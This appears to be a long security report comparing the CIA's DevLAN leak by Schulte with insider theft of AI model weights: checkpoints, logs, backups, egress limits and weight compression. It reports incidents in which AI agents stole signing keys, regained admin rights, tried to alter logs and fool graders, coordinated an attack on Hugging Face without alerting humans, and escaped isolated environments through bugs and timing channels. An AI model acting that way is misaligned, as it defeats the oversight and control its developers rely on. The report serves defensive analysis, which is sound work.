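Outsiders carried out these attacks, and neither study names a leading AI developer among the victims. The attacks are relevant to insider theft because Anyscale defends Ray's design on the grounds that it is safe if everyone who can reach it is trustworthy. A well-run company can meet that condition for outsiders by putting its cluster on a closed network. But its researchers are still on that network, and without authentication any of them could run a job that nobody can trace to a name. DevLAN also relied on the assumption that the people inside were trustworthy.

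### Ending a person's access

If a researcher leaves on bad terms, her company will probably disable her account within minutes. This prevents new logins but does not necessarily stop a training job she started last week, because the scheduler checked her permissions when she submitted it. The job may keep reading checkpoints and writing files until it ends. An SSH key on a forgotten machine may also still work, as Schulte's did.

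Access tokens can keep working after the company closes an account. A token is a credential that a service issues after a login so that programs don't have to present a password every time, and many services accept it until it expires. Suppose a token lasts for a time *L* and nobody can cancel it early. If the company closes the account at a random moment during that time, the token remains valid for another *L*/2 on average, and for almost *L* at worst. The average is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and six months for a one-year token.

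Some research systems do use tokens that last a year. OpenAI's agents obtained some from the package service on July 9. Those tokens did not make the agents administrators, but on July 13 agents stole the key the service uses to sign its tokens. Anyone with this key can make new tokens, so canceling the old ones accomplishes little until the owner replaces the key. On July 19, agents in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to become administrators again.

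A person's access ends only when the last of their credentials, sessions and jobs ends. The April 2016 transfer at the CIA failed because it left Schulte with a working key and session, and the lesson applies almost unchanged to research clusters. A company can test its procedure by giving a tester an ordinary researcher's account, removing it without warning, and checking what the tester can still reach an hour later. This test would have revealed both Schulte's key and his session.

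### Logs that an administrator cannot delete

The biggest difference between DevLAN and a modern cluster is where the logs can be kept. Schulte could edit the record of his commands because it was stored on the server he controlled. A company that rents its storage from a cloud provider can keep access logs off the machines its researchers control. When a program tries to open a checkpoint, the provider's identity system checks whether the account has permission, and the provider can record the request in an area that only the security team may open. A researcher with root on her own machine can erase that machine's logs, but root there doesn't give her access to the provider's record.

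This protection depends on how the company sets it up. Large cloud providers have usually logged administrative changes by default, but customers have had to turn on and pay for logs of individual file reads. Without those logs, copying a checkpoint may leave no record. The separation also fails if the researchers who build the cluster are administrators of the whole cloud account, since they could then turn off logging. If every job on a machine uses the machine's own identity, the log will show which machine read the weights but not whose job it was. A developer with its own data center can have the same separation but has to build it itself.

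OpenAI's incident is a partial test. The agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their own actions. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use, and that the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated graders rather than human reviewers. The alert that exposed them came from a tool that detected unusual requests involving identities and permissions. A cloud provider can record such requests independently of the machine making them. OpenAI had this alert the same day, whereas the CIA had none before WikiLeaks published.

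Even so, the alert did not prevent the loss. It came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. A person or program with administrator privileges can do a great deal in that time, though it would be a quick response to an ordinary intrusion.

Some of the secrets were credentials for the monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them to evade monitoring, but an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would look for them. Keeping logs out of an administrator's reach is of limited use if the same administrator can open the store that holds the monitoring system's keys. Casar's letter also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. He said OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied those reports.

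OpenAI has since announced a common baseline of monitoring for all its research environments, covering identity, networking and administrative changes. It also said that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had until then concentrated on internal coding work rather than research workloads. The CIA had similarly monitored its office network more closely than DevLAN, where the experimental work took place.

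### AI agents with a researcher's credentials

Unlike DevLAN, a research cluster can have AI agents as users. A researcher can ask an agent to write an experiment, run it on the cluster and fix whatever breaks. The simplest setup runs the agent under her own account, which lets it open every file she can. The logs then record the agent's actions under her name. If a checkpoint goes missing, she may not know whether the agent copied it, and investigators may not be able to tell which of them did, just as when several people share a password.

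The agents in the OpenAI incident started with less access than this. They shared a credential meant only for fetching software and later acquired stronger ones. An agent that starts with a researcher's permissions is already closer to the weights and may not need to break into anything.

Companies should also guard against agents differently than they would against someone like Schulte, who worked alone over several days and had to wait until his colleagues had left the office. According to Casar's letter, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated with one another, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and none of them alerted a human. When one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, it posted them where the others could use them. A company can't rely on copies of the same model to notice and report odd behavior, as one of Schulte's colleagues might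 have.

Giving each agent its own account would solve the attribution problem. The company could then grant the agent access to one experiment for one day, and cancel that access without locking the researcher out. A human could approve any request for wider permissions. This is harder when agents start other agents, because the permissions have to shrink at each step or the last agent in the chain will have as much power as the first.

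OpenAI has put more of its effort into watching what agents do. Its monitors now read the models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company estimates that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made that estimate after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, so the estimate is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle something new. The pause rule is probably the more important change, since the alert itself worked on June 27.

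## Backups, snapshots and stored checkpoints

The session Schulte kept open gave him control of a server, but the files he took were on another machine. Backups of the developers' wiki, Confluence, and their source-code store, Stash, went to a folder called Altabackups on a separate storage server. The Confluence virtual machine had this folder mounted, so it appeared there as if it were on the machine's own disk. Anyone with enough rights on the Confluence machine could open the backups without logging in to the storage server.

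### The evening of April 20, 2016

A snapshot is a saved state of a machine or disk that can be restored later. On April 16, before changing Confluence's passwords and keys, the new administrators took a snapshot of the virtual machine in case the change broke something. The precaution was sensible, but the snapshot preserved the old password and keys, and it stayed on a server that Schulte still controlled.

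Leedom, the government's forensic expert, described April 20 almost minute by minute in his testimony (2020 trial transcript, U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York). Staff learned from two emails that day that the Confluence wiki would move to new hardware the following Monday. After the move, Schulte would not have been able to control the wiki through the old server. At 5:29 p.m. he took a new snapshot of Confluence, named "bkup." At 5:35 he returned the machine to its April 16 state, which brought back the old password and keys. The storage server recorded that someone opened the two files of the March 3 backup at 5:42 and 5:43. At 6:51 Schulte returned Confluence to "bkup," which erased whatever the machine had recorded in the previous 76 minutes. Four minutes later he deleted that snapshot.

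Nobody found a record of the copying itself. Leedom inferred it from the files' access times, which change when someone reads or copies a file, and from the logs that Schulte deleted around the same time. The March 3 backup was the only one in the Confluence folder whose access time did not match its creation and modification times.

The published files support him. Another government expert, Michael Berger, dated the Confluence data on WikiLeaks to between the afternoon of March 2 and the early morning of March 3, according to trial testimony quoted by emptywheel. A thief who had copied the live wiki on April 20 would have had seven more weeks of material.

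The evidence for Stash was weaker. Its logs from January 14 to April 21 were missing, so prosecutors relied on the dates of the published files, which pointed to a copy made between February 26 and March 4. Schulte used such gaps when he gave his own closing argument at the second trial, telling the jury that there was no forensic trace of a login to the Confluence server, according to The Dissenter's *Jury Finds Former CIA Programmer Guilty Of Leaking CIA Hacking Materials*. But if Leedom was right about the reversal, it would have erased any such trace, so the lack of one is weak evidence either way.

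### Who could open the backups

Bellovin's argument about the shared password implies that a thief needed none of these maneuvers. In the declaration that emptywheel quotes, he said that anyone needed only a working user name and password for the Confluence virtual machine. He said that the password for one account, called "confluence," was on a web page that everyone in Schulte's old branch could open. He added that the organization used the same password for many other logins and that it worked both before and after April 16.

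Leedom had testified that a regular user could not reach the backups. His example was a person reading a wiki page in a browser, and that person would not see a backup folder. Bellovin was describing a person who logged in to the machine that hosted the wiki, so the two experts were partly talking about different users. They still disagreed about whether an ordinary login was enough, because Leedom said that only an administrative user could open the folder. The government told the court that Bellovin was wrong but said it would explain why only if he testified, and the public record does not settle the question.

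If Bellovin was right, Schulte did not need to restore his old rights to read the backups, although the reversal would still have hidden what he did. Either way, the backups were only as safe as the wiki machine. Leedom testified that the administrators never removed the folder from that machine, and it was still mounted on April 25.

An organization may guard a backup less well than the live system it came from. Confluence could restrict a page to one branch, as it did with the page of server passwords. A backup puts all the pages into a few files, and anyone who copies those files can read every page regardless of Confluence's restrictions. The machine that makes a backup seldom needs to read old ones. If the storage server had let Confluence add new backups but not open earlier ones, a thief with full control of the Confluence machine would have had to break into a second system to read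 them.

The second lesson is that snapshots can restore old permissions along with old data. On April 16 the administrators changed the passwords but kept a snapshot in which the old ones still worked. They could have deleted the snapshot once they knew the new passwords worked, or moved it to a server that only they controlled. A block on the storage server would also have stayed in place when the snapshot was restored, because restoring one machine does not change the settings of another.

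Two days later, on April 18, an administrator called Dave in court changed the permissions on Stash and made another precautionary backup. He kept one copy at his desk and another on a hard drive that he later misplaced, and he could not recall whether he had wiped the drive. There is no evidence that anyone took it. But both copies came from an effort to tighten security, and nobody was assigned to delete them afterward.

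Old data on DevLAN stayed available to users indefinitely, a failing that the CIA's task force noted. If an organization never removes old material from its users' reach, a thief can take years of work in one evening.

### Why a training run leaves so many copies

AI developers save checkpoints for much the same reason that the CIA backed up its wiki, but they do it far more often because large training runs often break down. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report by Lablup, which makes software for running AI clusters, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs.

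Lablup's own data come from a smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, which several companies used in 2025 to train a model with 102 billion weights. Over 55 days, Lablup detected 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 terabytes each, usually a little over two hours apart. Stored data grew from about 450 to 963 terabytes, mainly because of the checkpoints. The checkpoints add up to roughly 680 terabytes, which is more than the growth, so either the operators deleted some or the storage system compressed them. Most of the data the run had written was still stored at the end.

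A standard formula shows how often it pays to save. Let *δ* be the time that one save takes, *T* the time between saves, and *M* the average time between failures. Saving uses up a share *δ*/*T* of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and wastes *T*/2 of work, so failures use up a share *T*/(2*M*). The total cost is

*δ*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*),

which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*δM*).

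On Lablup's cluster, a save took about 18 seconds and failures came every 56 hours, so the best interval between saves was about 45 minutes, a third of the interval the team used. With Meta's failure rate and the same 18 seconds, it would be between 10 and 11 minutes. Bigger clusters and faster saving both give developers reason to save more checkpoints. The formula doesn't account for what it takes to guard each extra copy.

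*TierCheck* (2026) describes an experimental system that records the changes to a model at every training step. To use these records, a thief would also need the full checkpoint they build on. The system automatically deletes old records to limit the space they take. As in most storage, the timing of deletion depends on the need for space, not on how sensitive the data is.

### One model and its copies

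Leading developers do not publish lists of their checkpoints, but a few openly documented models show how developing one model can produce many of them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models released with checkpoints from every stage of development. Several models were derived from a single base model, including Think, which reasons step by step before it answers; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which is for research on reinforcement learning. Each variant had its own training and its own saved checkpoints. The Olmo checkpoints were meant to be public, but a developer that sells access to its models produces a similar series and has to protect it.

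Other stored checkpoints may be similar or even identical to a model's final weights. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that the makers of the earlier OLMo 2 trained the middle stage of their models several times on differently ordered data, then merged several of the results to make the 7-billion and 13-billion-weight versions. It also reports that the main copy of one 13-billion-weight model was identical to a checkpoint stored under the name of its training step. An administrator who restricted access only to the main copy would have left the same weights available in that checkpoint.

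Suppose a developer finishes a model and puts it to use. In a conventional setup, its copies would look roughly like this:

| Copy | Who or what reads it | When it goes away | Record that a read leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate saves | The training run, evaluation jobs, researchers studying the training | When space runs short, or never | An entry at the store, if read logging is on |
| Final weights | Fine-tuning jobs, deployment engineers | Often never | The same |
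| Fine-tuned variants | The team that made them, testers | When the team cleans up | Depends on where the team put them |
| Compressed versions | Deployment engineers, serving machines | When a newer version replaces them | Depends on where the engineers built them |
| Evaluation copies | Evaluation jobs, administrators of those machines | When someone clears the disk | One entry for the download, often none for later reads |
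| Regional replicas | Serving machines in that region | When the region stops offering the model | An entry in that region, if read logging is on there |
| Serving copies in memory | The serving program, administrators of the machine | When the program stops | An entry for the load, usually none for reading the memory |

A compressed version of a model stores each weight with fewer digits, so it runs faster and on less hardware. It usually behaves much like the original, and a thief who only wants to use the model may prefer it. A company that guards the final weights but protects the compressed files less carefully therefore leaves a near-equivalent copy easier to steal.

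Companies keep copies of a model in several regions so that they can run it close to their customers. On Amazon Web Services, a customized model exists by default only in the region and account where the customer made it, but the customer can copy some types of model to other regions, according to *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region* (2026). A customer who receives a model from another account has to copy it before using it. Someone has to set the permissions correctly in each new region.

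Temporary copies can outlast the job that made them. Lablup found that when training restarted, some machines fetched only part of their data from storage because the rest was still in memory from the previous session. A program that reads these leftover copies doesn't request the data from the storage server, so the server's log would not show the read.

Better engineering sometimes reduces the number of copies as a side effect. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built to handle its checkpoints. A checkpoint from a run on thousands of GPUs is split into pieces that do not match the layout needed for a job on eight. ByteDance's engineers used to run scripts that downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result as a new file. The new system rearranges the pieces while a job loads them, which saves time and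 removes the need for the extra copy.

### Keeping old weights and leaving them within reach

Final weights may never be deleted. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The files therefore remain after customers lose access to a retired model. Its reasons included research on past models, users who value a particular model, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full retirement process, on January 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

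Keeping a retired model's weights doesn't have to repeat the CIA's mistake. The task force objected to old data being available to users, and a company can keep weights without making them available. It could encrypt the model, store it on machines with no connection to the research cluster and require two people to approve bringing it back. Anthropic's commitment allows that arrangement or a much looser one.

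ByteDance's arrangement was closer to DevLAN's. Wan and colleagues wrote that all checkpoint files "must be preserved for traceability." The system moved old ones from fast disks to cheaper, slower ones but kept the original file paths so that users would not notice. Unless someone separately changed the permissions, a job that could open a checkpoint in the week it was made could still open it years later at the same path. This helps a researcher trace a fault back to its origin, but it also means that nobody ever has to decide whether she still needs access. A company can shut off access to an old or unfinished model without first working out how much it would be worth to a thief.

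### Why bulk reading is a poor alarm

The obvious way to catch someone stealing a checkpoint is to watch for anyone reading a whole one. On a research cluster this happens all day. Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's platform had to rearrange a checkpoint over six months:

| Purpose | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming a training run | 1,870 | 5% |
| Moving a model to another stage of training | 13,080 | 38% |
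| Evaluating a model | 19,844 | 57% |

The total is about 190 loads a day, excluding those in which the pieces already fit. Only about one in twenty of the counted loads resumed a run, which is the usual reason engineers give for keeping checkpoints.

Even a much better alarm, one that always caught a theft and wrongly flagged only 1% of legitimate loads, would have raised about 348 false alarms over the six months. If one theft took place in that period, any given alarm would have a 1 in 349 chance, or about 0.3%, of being the real one. A security team could investigate two false alarms a day, but each would involve an employee with valid permission reading a model that people at the company read all the time. A tired investigator could easily dismiss the real theft as another false alarm, much as OpenAI's responders dismissed the alert of June 27.

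Such an alarm would have been easier to set on DevLAN. If only one Confluence backup had an unusual access time, people rarely opened old backups, and an alert on any such read would have produced few false alarms. An access time is also a much weaker clue on a busy checkpoint, because it records only the latest read, so the next evaluation job would overwrite the record of the thief's.

The same alert could work for checkpoints that are no longer in use. ByteDance's engineers noticed that evaluation jobs usually downloaded a new checkpoint soon after it appeared, and that reads then fell sharply unless something had gone wrong in training. A read of a year-old checkpoint would therefore be worth investigating. Some legitimate research would also set off the alert. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, for example, tested checkpoints from all stages of a model family to see when biases emerged.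 Such studies are rare enough that researchers could register them in advance.

For current checkpoints, a company has to look at other evidence, such as which job read the file, whether the job then did any training or evaluation, and where its output went. ByteDance's system already collected some of the data needed for this. It recorded the file path, size and duration of each operation, and part of the storage system could authenticate users and limit the rate of their requests. But the alerts that Wan and colleagues describe went to engineers when reading became unexpectedly slow, so a thief copying at normal speed would not have triggered them.

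Cloud customers may have no record that a checkpoint was read if they have not turned on logs of individual reads. AWS charges extra for these logs, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* warns that they can be large. Logs cost more for busier checkpoint stores, so companies have a financial reason to leave them off where the most people read the weights.

### Whether restoring a checkpoint restores old rights

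Schulte's reversal has no direct counterpart in a checkpoint, because loading an old checkpoint restores an old model without changing the researcher's current permissions. A checkpoint holds only the weights and the data needed to resume training, and the contents that Wan and colleagues list include no accounts or passwords.

The reversal worked on DevLAN because the Confluence machine checked logins against passwords and keys stored on its own disk. When Schulte returned the disk to its April 16 state, the machine accepted the old key again. In cloud storage, the provider's identity system usually checks credentials, and it is separate from both the file and the researcher's machine. A researcher who restores an old copy of her machine may recover an expired credential, but the provider will still reject it.

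Some services, however, let a customer attach permissions to an individual file, and companies also run systems, such as notebook servers, that keep their own lists of users. Restoring one of these systems from a snapshot could revive a departed researcher's account, as it revived Schulte's.

Rolling back configuration is the more likely route. Many companies write their permissions into configuration files, keep every past version, and let software apply the newest one. Suppose a company removes a researcher on Monday from the group that can read checkpoints. On Wednesday an unrelated change breaks the cluster, and an engineer fixes it by restoring the previous week's version. The researcher can now read the weights again, and the engineer may not know. Training teams have many chances to make this kind of mistake. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how engineers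 keep merging new code during runs that last for months, and a team that returns to an earlier checkpoint may want the code and settings that went with it.

Such a rollback can also turn off read logging. A technical page by the security company Trend Micro shows that Google Cloud keeps the setting for read logging in the same policy that lists a project's permissions. An engineer who restores an old version of that policy could give former readers access again and stop recording what they read.

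Unlike on DevLAN, the change itself leaves a record. *Cloud Audit Logs with Cloud Storage* classes a change to a storage area's permissions as administrative activity, which Google Cloud logs separately from reads. As with snapshots, rolling back a cloud configuration can restore old access rights, but someone who compares permissions before and after each rollback will see them. The comparison has to be automatic, since a rollback looks like routine maintenance and few people would read the log without a reason.

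### Microsoft's exposed backups

In September 2023, the security company Wiz reported that Microsoft's AI researchers had exposed 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations, while publishing open-source training data on GitHub. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Microsoft Teams messages (Wiz, *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*). The training data was for image recognition (Morris, 2023, *Microsoft AI researchers accidentally leak 38TB of company data*). The exposure began in July 2020 (Paganini, 2023, *Microsoft AI research division accidentally exposed 38TB of sensitive data*).

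The researchers had shared their files through a SAS token, a signed link that gives anyone who has it access to storage in Microsoft's cloud. They could have limited the link to the files they meant to publish, but it also gave access to the private material. Getting the passwords on those two workstations would normally have required breaking into the machines, but copies were available through a public link for about three years.

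Microsoft played down the damage, saying that the backups belonged to two former employees, no customer data was exposed and no other internal services were at risk, according to The Stack. Even by this account, the backups still existed after the employees had left. Disabling a departing employee's account does not affect copies of their disk, or any colleagues' messages and shared keys on them.

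The case differs from Schulte's in most other ways. The researchers made a mistake, an outside company found it, and no theft is known to have followed. The public account does not describe secret model weights among the files. The case does show that an AI team at one of the world's largest technology companies kept workstation backups in the same storage as data for publication, and that one wrong setting exposed both. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups insider access and misconfigured access to stored files as one route to stealing a deployed model. That grouping makes sense for a checkpoint store, because one overly broad permission could let a careless publisher expose the checkpoints by accident or let a stranger or disgruntled employee steal them.

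The token also shows a limit of keeping permissions apart from data. The Stack quotes Wiz's warning that an administrator cannot know that such a token exists or where it is circulating, so a review of who may read the storage would have missed it. Canceling a token meant replacing the account key that had signed it, which also disabled every other token signed with that key. On a cluster where hundreds of jobs depend on such tokens, canceling one forgotten token could stop them all, so an engineer who isn't sure that anyone has misused it has a strong reason to wait.

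## Whether model weights are too large to steal

A person who has opened a checkpoint still has to get it out of the company. An AI developer looks better placed to prevent this than the CIA was, because documents and source code are usually small, while the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. In 2024, RAND included among its technical assumptions that models would keep growing and that their size made theft "easier to monitor or prevent."

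Model weights are too large to steal only if the thief needs the whole file and cannot shrink it much, the file has to leave through a channel that the company can narrow or watch, and the transfer takes long enough for someone to notice. The need for the whole file is the safest of these assumptions. Each layer of a model works on the output of the layer before, so a model with half its layers missing is close to useless. Whether the other assumptions hold depends on who the thief is.

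Because checkpoints are so large, a company can watch for theft by setting an alert on large outgoing transfers. This should produce far fewer false alarms than an alert on reads, since jobs on a research cluster open whole checkpoints all day but few need to send one outside.

### How much the insiders took

The CIA never learned how much it had lost. Its task force estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, which it compared to between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages in Microsoft Word. The low estimate is small by the standards of model weights, but the high one is equivalent to 17 copies of a two-terabyte model.

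The timeline from Schulte's trials fits the lower part of the range better. On the evening of April 20, he had 69 minutes to copy files between opening the Confluence backup and carrying out the reversal that hid his work. At 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for office networks, a connection can move about 520 gigabytes in that time, and 34 terabytes would need one 66 times as fast. This is only a rough check, because DevLAN may have been faster and Schulte may have copied other files on other days.

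The figure usually given for Martin, 50 terabytes, is the amount of data on all the devices investigators seized from him. According to the court filing quoted in eWeek's *DOJ Claims NSA Contractor Stole 50TB of Data*, they took thousands of pages of documents, along with dozens of computers and storage devices "containing, conservatively, fifty terabytes of information." No one had yet worked out how much of that data was classified or came from an agency, but CyberScoop's *Former NSA contractor sentenced to 9 years for theft of government info* describes the 50 terabytes as the volume of classified documents he possessed. The figure can't measure the theft, but it does show how much data one person can keep at home. Fifty terabytes is the size of 25 copies of a two-terabyte model.

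### The Gold folder

The best evidence that size stopped any of these thefts is the Gold folder, the collection of finished tools that WikiLeaks apparently never got. The folder held several terabytes, and the task force thought this made it harder to export. Copying three terabytes at 1 gigabit per second would take 6.7 hours, and Schulte had 69 minutes, which gives that view some support.

But Gold's better protection may have saved it. The task force can't have thought that size alone ruled out such a theft, since it said the thief might have taken 34 terabytes, several times the size of Gold.

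The U.S. Department of Justice describes the theft more broadly, saying that Schulte stole copies of the "entire" tool development archives. The two accounts agree if the archives were the backups of Stash and Confluence, which the task force believed WikiLeaks had in full, and if Gold was separate from them. If the department meant to include Gold, then its size did not stop Schulte from taking it, and WikiLeaks either never received it or chose not to publish it.

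### How long a trillion weights take to move

A model's file size is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes. A compressed version that uses four bits (half a byte) per weight takes up 0.5 terabytes.

A full training checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone. In one common setup, it holds four values for every weight: the two-byte version used in most calculations, a more precise four-byte copy, and two running averages of four bytes each. That makes 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for the trillion-weight model. The checkpoints that Lablup measured on its cluster of 504 GPUs came to about 13 bytes per weight. The extra data offers little protection, because a thief who only wants to run the model can take just the 2 terabytes of two-byte weights.

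Transferring *S* bytes over a connection of *R* bits per second takes 8*S*/*R* seconds, since a byte has eight bits.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint | 14 TB | 31 hours | 13 days | 3.5 years |
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days | 185 days |
| Weights at four bits each | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 11 hours | 46 days |

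How long it takes to steal two terabytes therefore depends almost entirely on the connection. Large data centers often have outside connections of 100 gigabits per second or more, which could transfer the weights in less than three minutes. Unless something slows the transfer, the company would have no time to react.

Copying weights to a portable drive is also fast. A pocket-sized drive can hold two terabytes, and one that writes 1 gigabyte per second fills up in about 33 minutes. If AI models grew tenfold, as RAND's assumption of continued growth allows, the weights would take up 20 terabytes and still fit on a single large desktop hard drive.

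Once weights leak, their size does little to stop them from spreading. RAND counted one or perhaps two leading models that had leaked irretrievably by 2024, citing Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Both had far fewer than a trillion weights, but a file-sharing network splits a large file among its users in the same way as a small one.

### Capping what leaves the network

A company can deliberately slow the connection with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. Equipment at the edge of the protected network counts the outgoing data, then slows or blocks whatever goes over the cap.

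Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released with the model Claude Opus 4, describes such egress limits among the security measures the company had added. (AI Safety Level 3 is Anthropic's own standard, separate from RAND's SL3.) Most of the measures followed established practice at other companies, but the egress limits were more experimental, and Anthropic called them "preliminary." It hoped eventually to set them so low that even a thief deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights unnoticed. The paper doesn't give the rate, so an outsider cannot tell whether stealing a Claude model under the limit would have taken hours or months.

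To set the limits, Anthropic first had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. It said that this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

A low cap is hard to keep because some large transfers are legitimate. Researchers mostly need to move graphs, logs and text out of the cluster, and a modest cap would rarely get in their way. But when the company releases a model, it has to copy the full weights from the training cluster to the machines that serve customers. That transfer needs an exception to the cap, and a thief who can use the exception can copy the weights out too. Anthropic's list of next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls.

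Outbound traffic is even harder to cap on the machines that serve customers. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, considered a service that sends about ten pages of text a day to each of 100 million users, or 3 terabytes in total. The model in their example has 1.8 trillion weights and takes up 3.6 terabytes, so the service sends out nearly the model's size in ordinary answers every day. Any cap on total traffic low enough to stop a patient thief would also cut off customers.

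Even where a company can set a low cap, the cap only buys time, and someone has to use that time to catch the thief. Brown and colleagues express this with a simple formula. If a security team has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft on each day, and the transfer takes *T* days, then

P(the thief finishes unnoticed) = (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

They assumed that *p*, the daily chance of detection, was 0.1%, reasoning that a careful attacker would keep his activity low. At 1 megabit per second, two terabytes take 185 days to copy, and the thief would have an 83% chance of finishing. If *p* were 1%, his chance would fall to 16%. Nobody has measured *p* at an AI company, but the formula shows that a cap on transfer speed achieves little without good monitoring.

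### Insiders who can ask for access

Anthropic's standard also left out the kind of thief most like Schulte. It distinguished basic insiders from sophisticated ones by their access rather than their skill. A sophisticated insider was anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. In May 2025 the company treated the risk from these people as outside the standard's scope, although it said it would keep improving its defenses against them. On an ordinary research cluster, the definition would cover every administrator and every researcher who fine-tunes models.

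Another of Anthropic's measures does apply to such people. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. On DevLAN, Schulte opened the backups without anyone's approval. But the approver can judge only the stated reason, and an employee on a research cluster who plans to steal the weights will usually also have a real reason to use them, such as fine-tuning the model.

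If the administrators of the research cluster control the egress limit, one of them can raise it for an evening and lower it afterward, much as Schulte changed the state of the Confluence machine and then changed it back. A company that wants protection from its own administrators has to give control of the limit to people who have no access to the weights, as it should with control of the logs.

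### How far a thief can shrink the weights

The times in the table assume that the thief takes the weights in a ready-to-use format. Brown and colleagues examined how much a thief could shrink the file if willing to repair the model with further training afterward. They reported reductions of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs," compared with the two to four times common in ordinary use.

Their direct tests support the lower end of that range better than the upper end. Most of the tests used small models, and the main measure was a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing scores about 25%. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 56.5% before compression and 54.9% after compression to 1.15 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. When compressed about 28 times, the same model scored 48.4%.

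A larger model, with 7 billion weights, did worse than the smaller one. Shrinking it by a little over ten times cut its score from 70.5% to 48.5%. The researchers had given it much less repair training, which may explain part of the loss, but a thief who got this result would have a much weaker model than the one he stole.

Brown and colleagues extrapolate that a larger model, with 70 billion weights, might shrink by a factor of 160, because its compressed weights stayed very close to the originals. They did not fully test what the compressed model could still do. They also present evidence that larger models are easier to compress. If that holds for models with a trillion weights, the argument that weights are too large to steal gets weaker as models grow. But the study has not yet shown that a leading model would keep its abilities after a hundredfold reduction.

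A company that doubts the hundredfold figure still has reason to worry, because smaller reductions also raise the odds of theft considerably. The next table applies the formula to a trillion-weight model behind a cap of 1 megabit per second.

| What the thief sends | Size | Days needed | Chance of finishing if *p* = 0.1% | If *p* = 1% | If *p* = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 TB | 185 | 83% | 16% | nearly 0 |
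| Weights at four bits each | 0.5 TB | 46 | 95% | 63% | under 1% |
| 16 times smaller | 125 GB | 12 | 99% | 89% | 30% |
| 100 times smaller | 20 GB | 1.9 | nearly 100% | 98% | 82% |

The second row requires no new research. If a developer already keeps a four-bit version for its own use, a thief can take that file, which raises his chance of success at *p* = 1% from 16% to 63%. The egress limit has to be based on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, which may be far smaller than the main one.

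Brown and colleagues consider a remote attacker who has already broken into a server that runs the model. He "cannot upload weights to a USB drive" and has to hide the data in answers to accounts he controls. Under their assumptions, stealing the full weights through a service that sends only text would take about 6,000 days, or 188 days if the weights were first shrunk 32-fold. If each user also receives one image a day, the times drop to 118 days and less than 4 days. They concede that their estimates do not account for a thief becoming easier to notice as he sends more data, which would help the defender.

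An insider with a drive gains much less from compression. A drive that holds two terabytes already fits in his pocket, and shrinking the file would save him half an hour of copying but damage the model. The study is a strong reason to lower egress limits and watch outgoing traffic closely, but it has little relevance to a theft like Schulte's.

One of the defenses in the study would apply to both kinds of thief. Brown and colleagues hid a mark in a model's weights that records the time and place of each copy, and they could still read it after further training. They did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The mark works however the file leaves the company, and investigators could use it to identify which copy the thief took. But the owner needs the stolen weights to read the mark, and can get them if the thief posts them online but not if a state keeps them for its own use.

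### Training without the live internet

OpenAI has gone further than a cap. In October 2026, it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved the training and testing of its most advanced models into offline environments. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models now work with a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes this isolation as one of several layers of defense. The company had cut its training clusters off from the outside internet both in the network and in the underlying cloud services.

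The change followed the Hugging Face incident in July and a second failure on September 20. A research model in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it found and used one wrong setting in a DNS resolver, the service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, to get limited access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1.

OpenAI then told its strongest models to try to break out, in tests that used hundreds of billions of tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write). Some escaped their isolated environments through a series of software bugs. Kitson reports that others manipulated hardware timing to pass messages between machines that should have had no contact. OpenAI concedes that it cannot guarantee the boundary will hold against more capable models.

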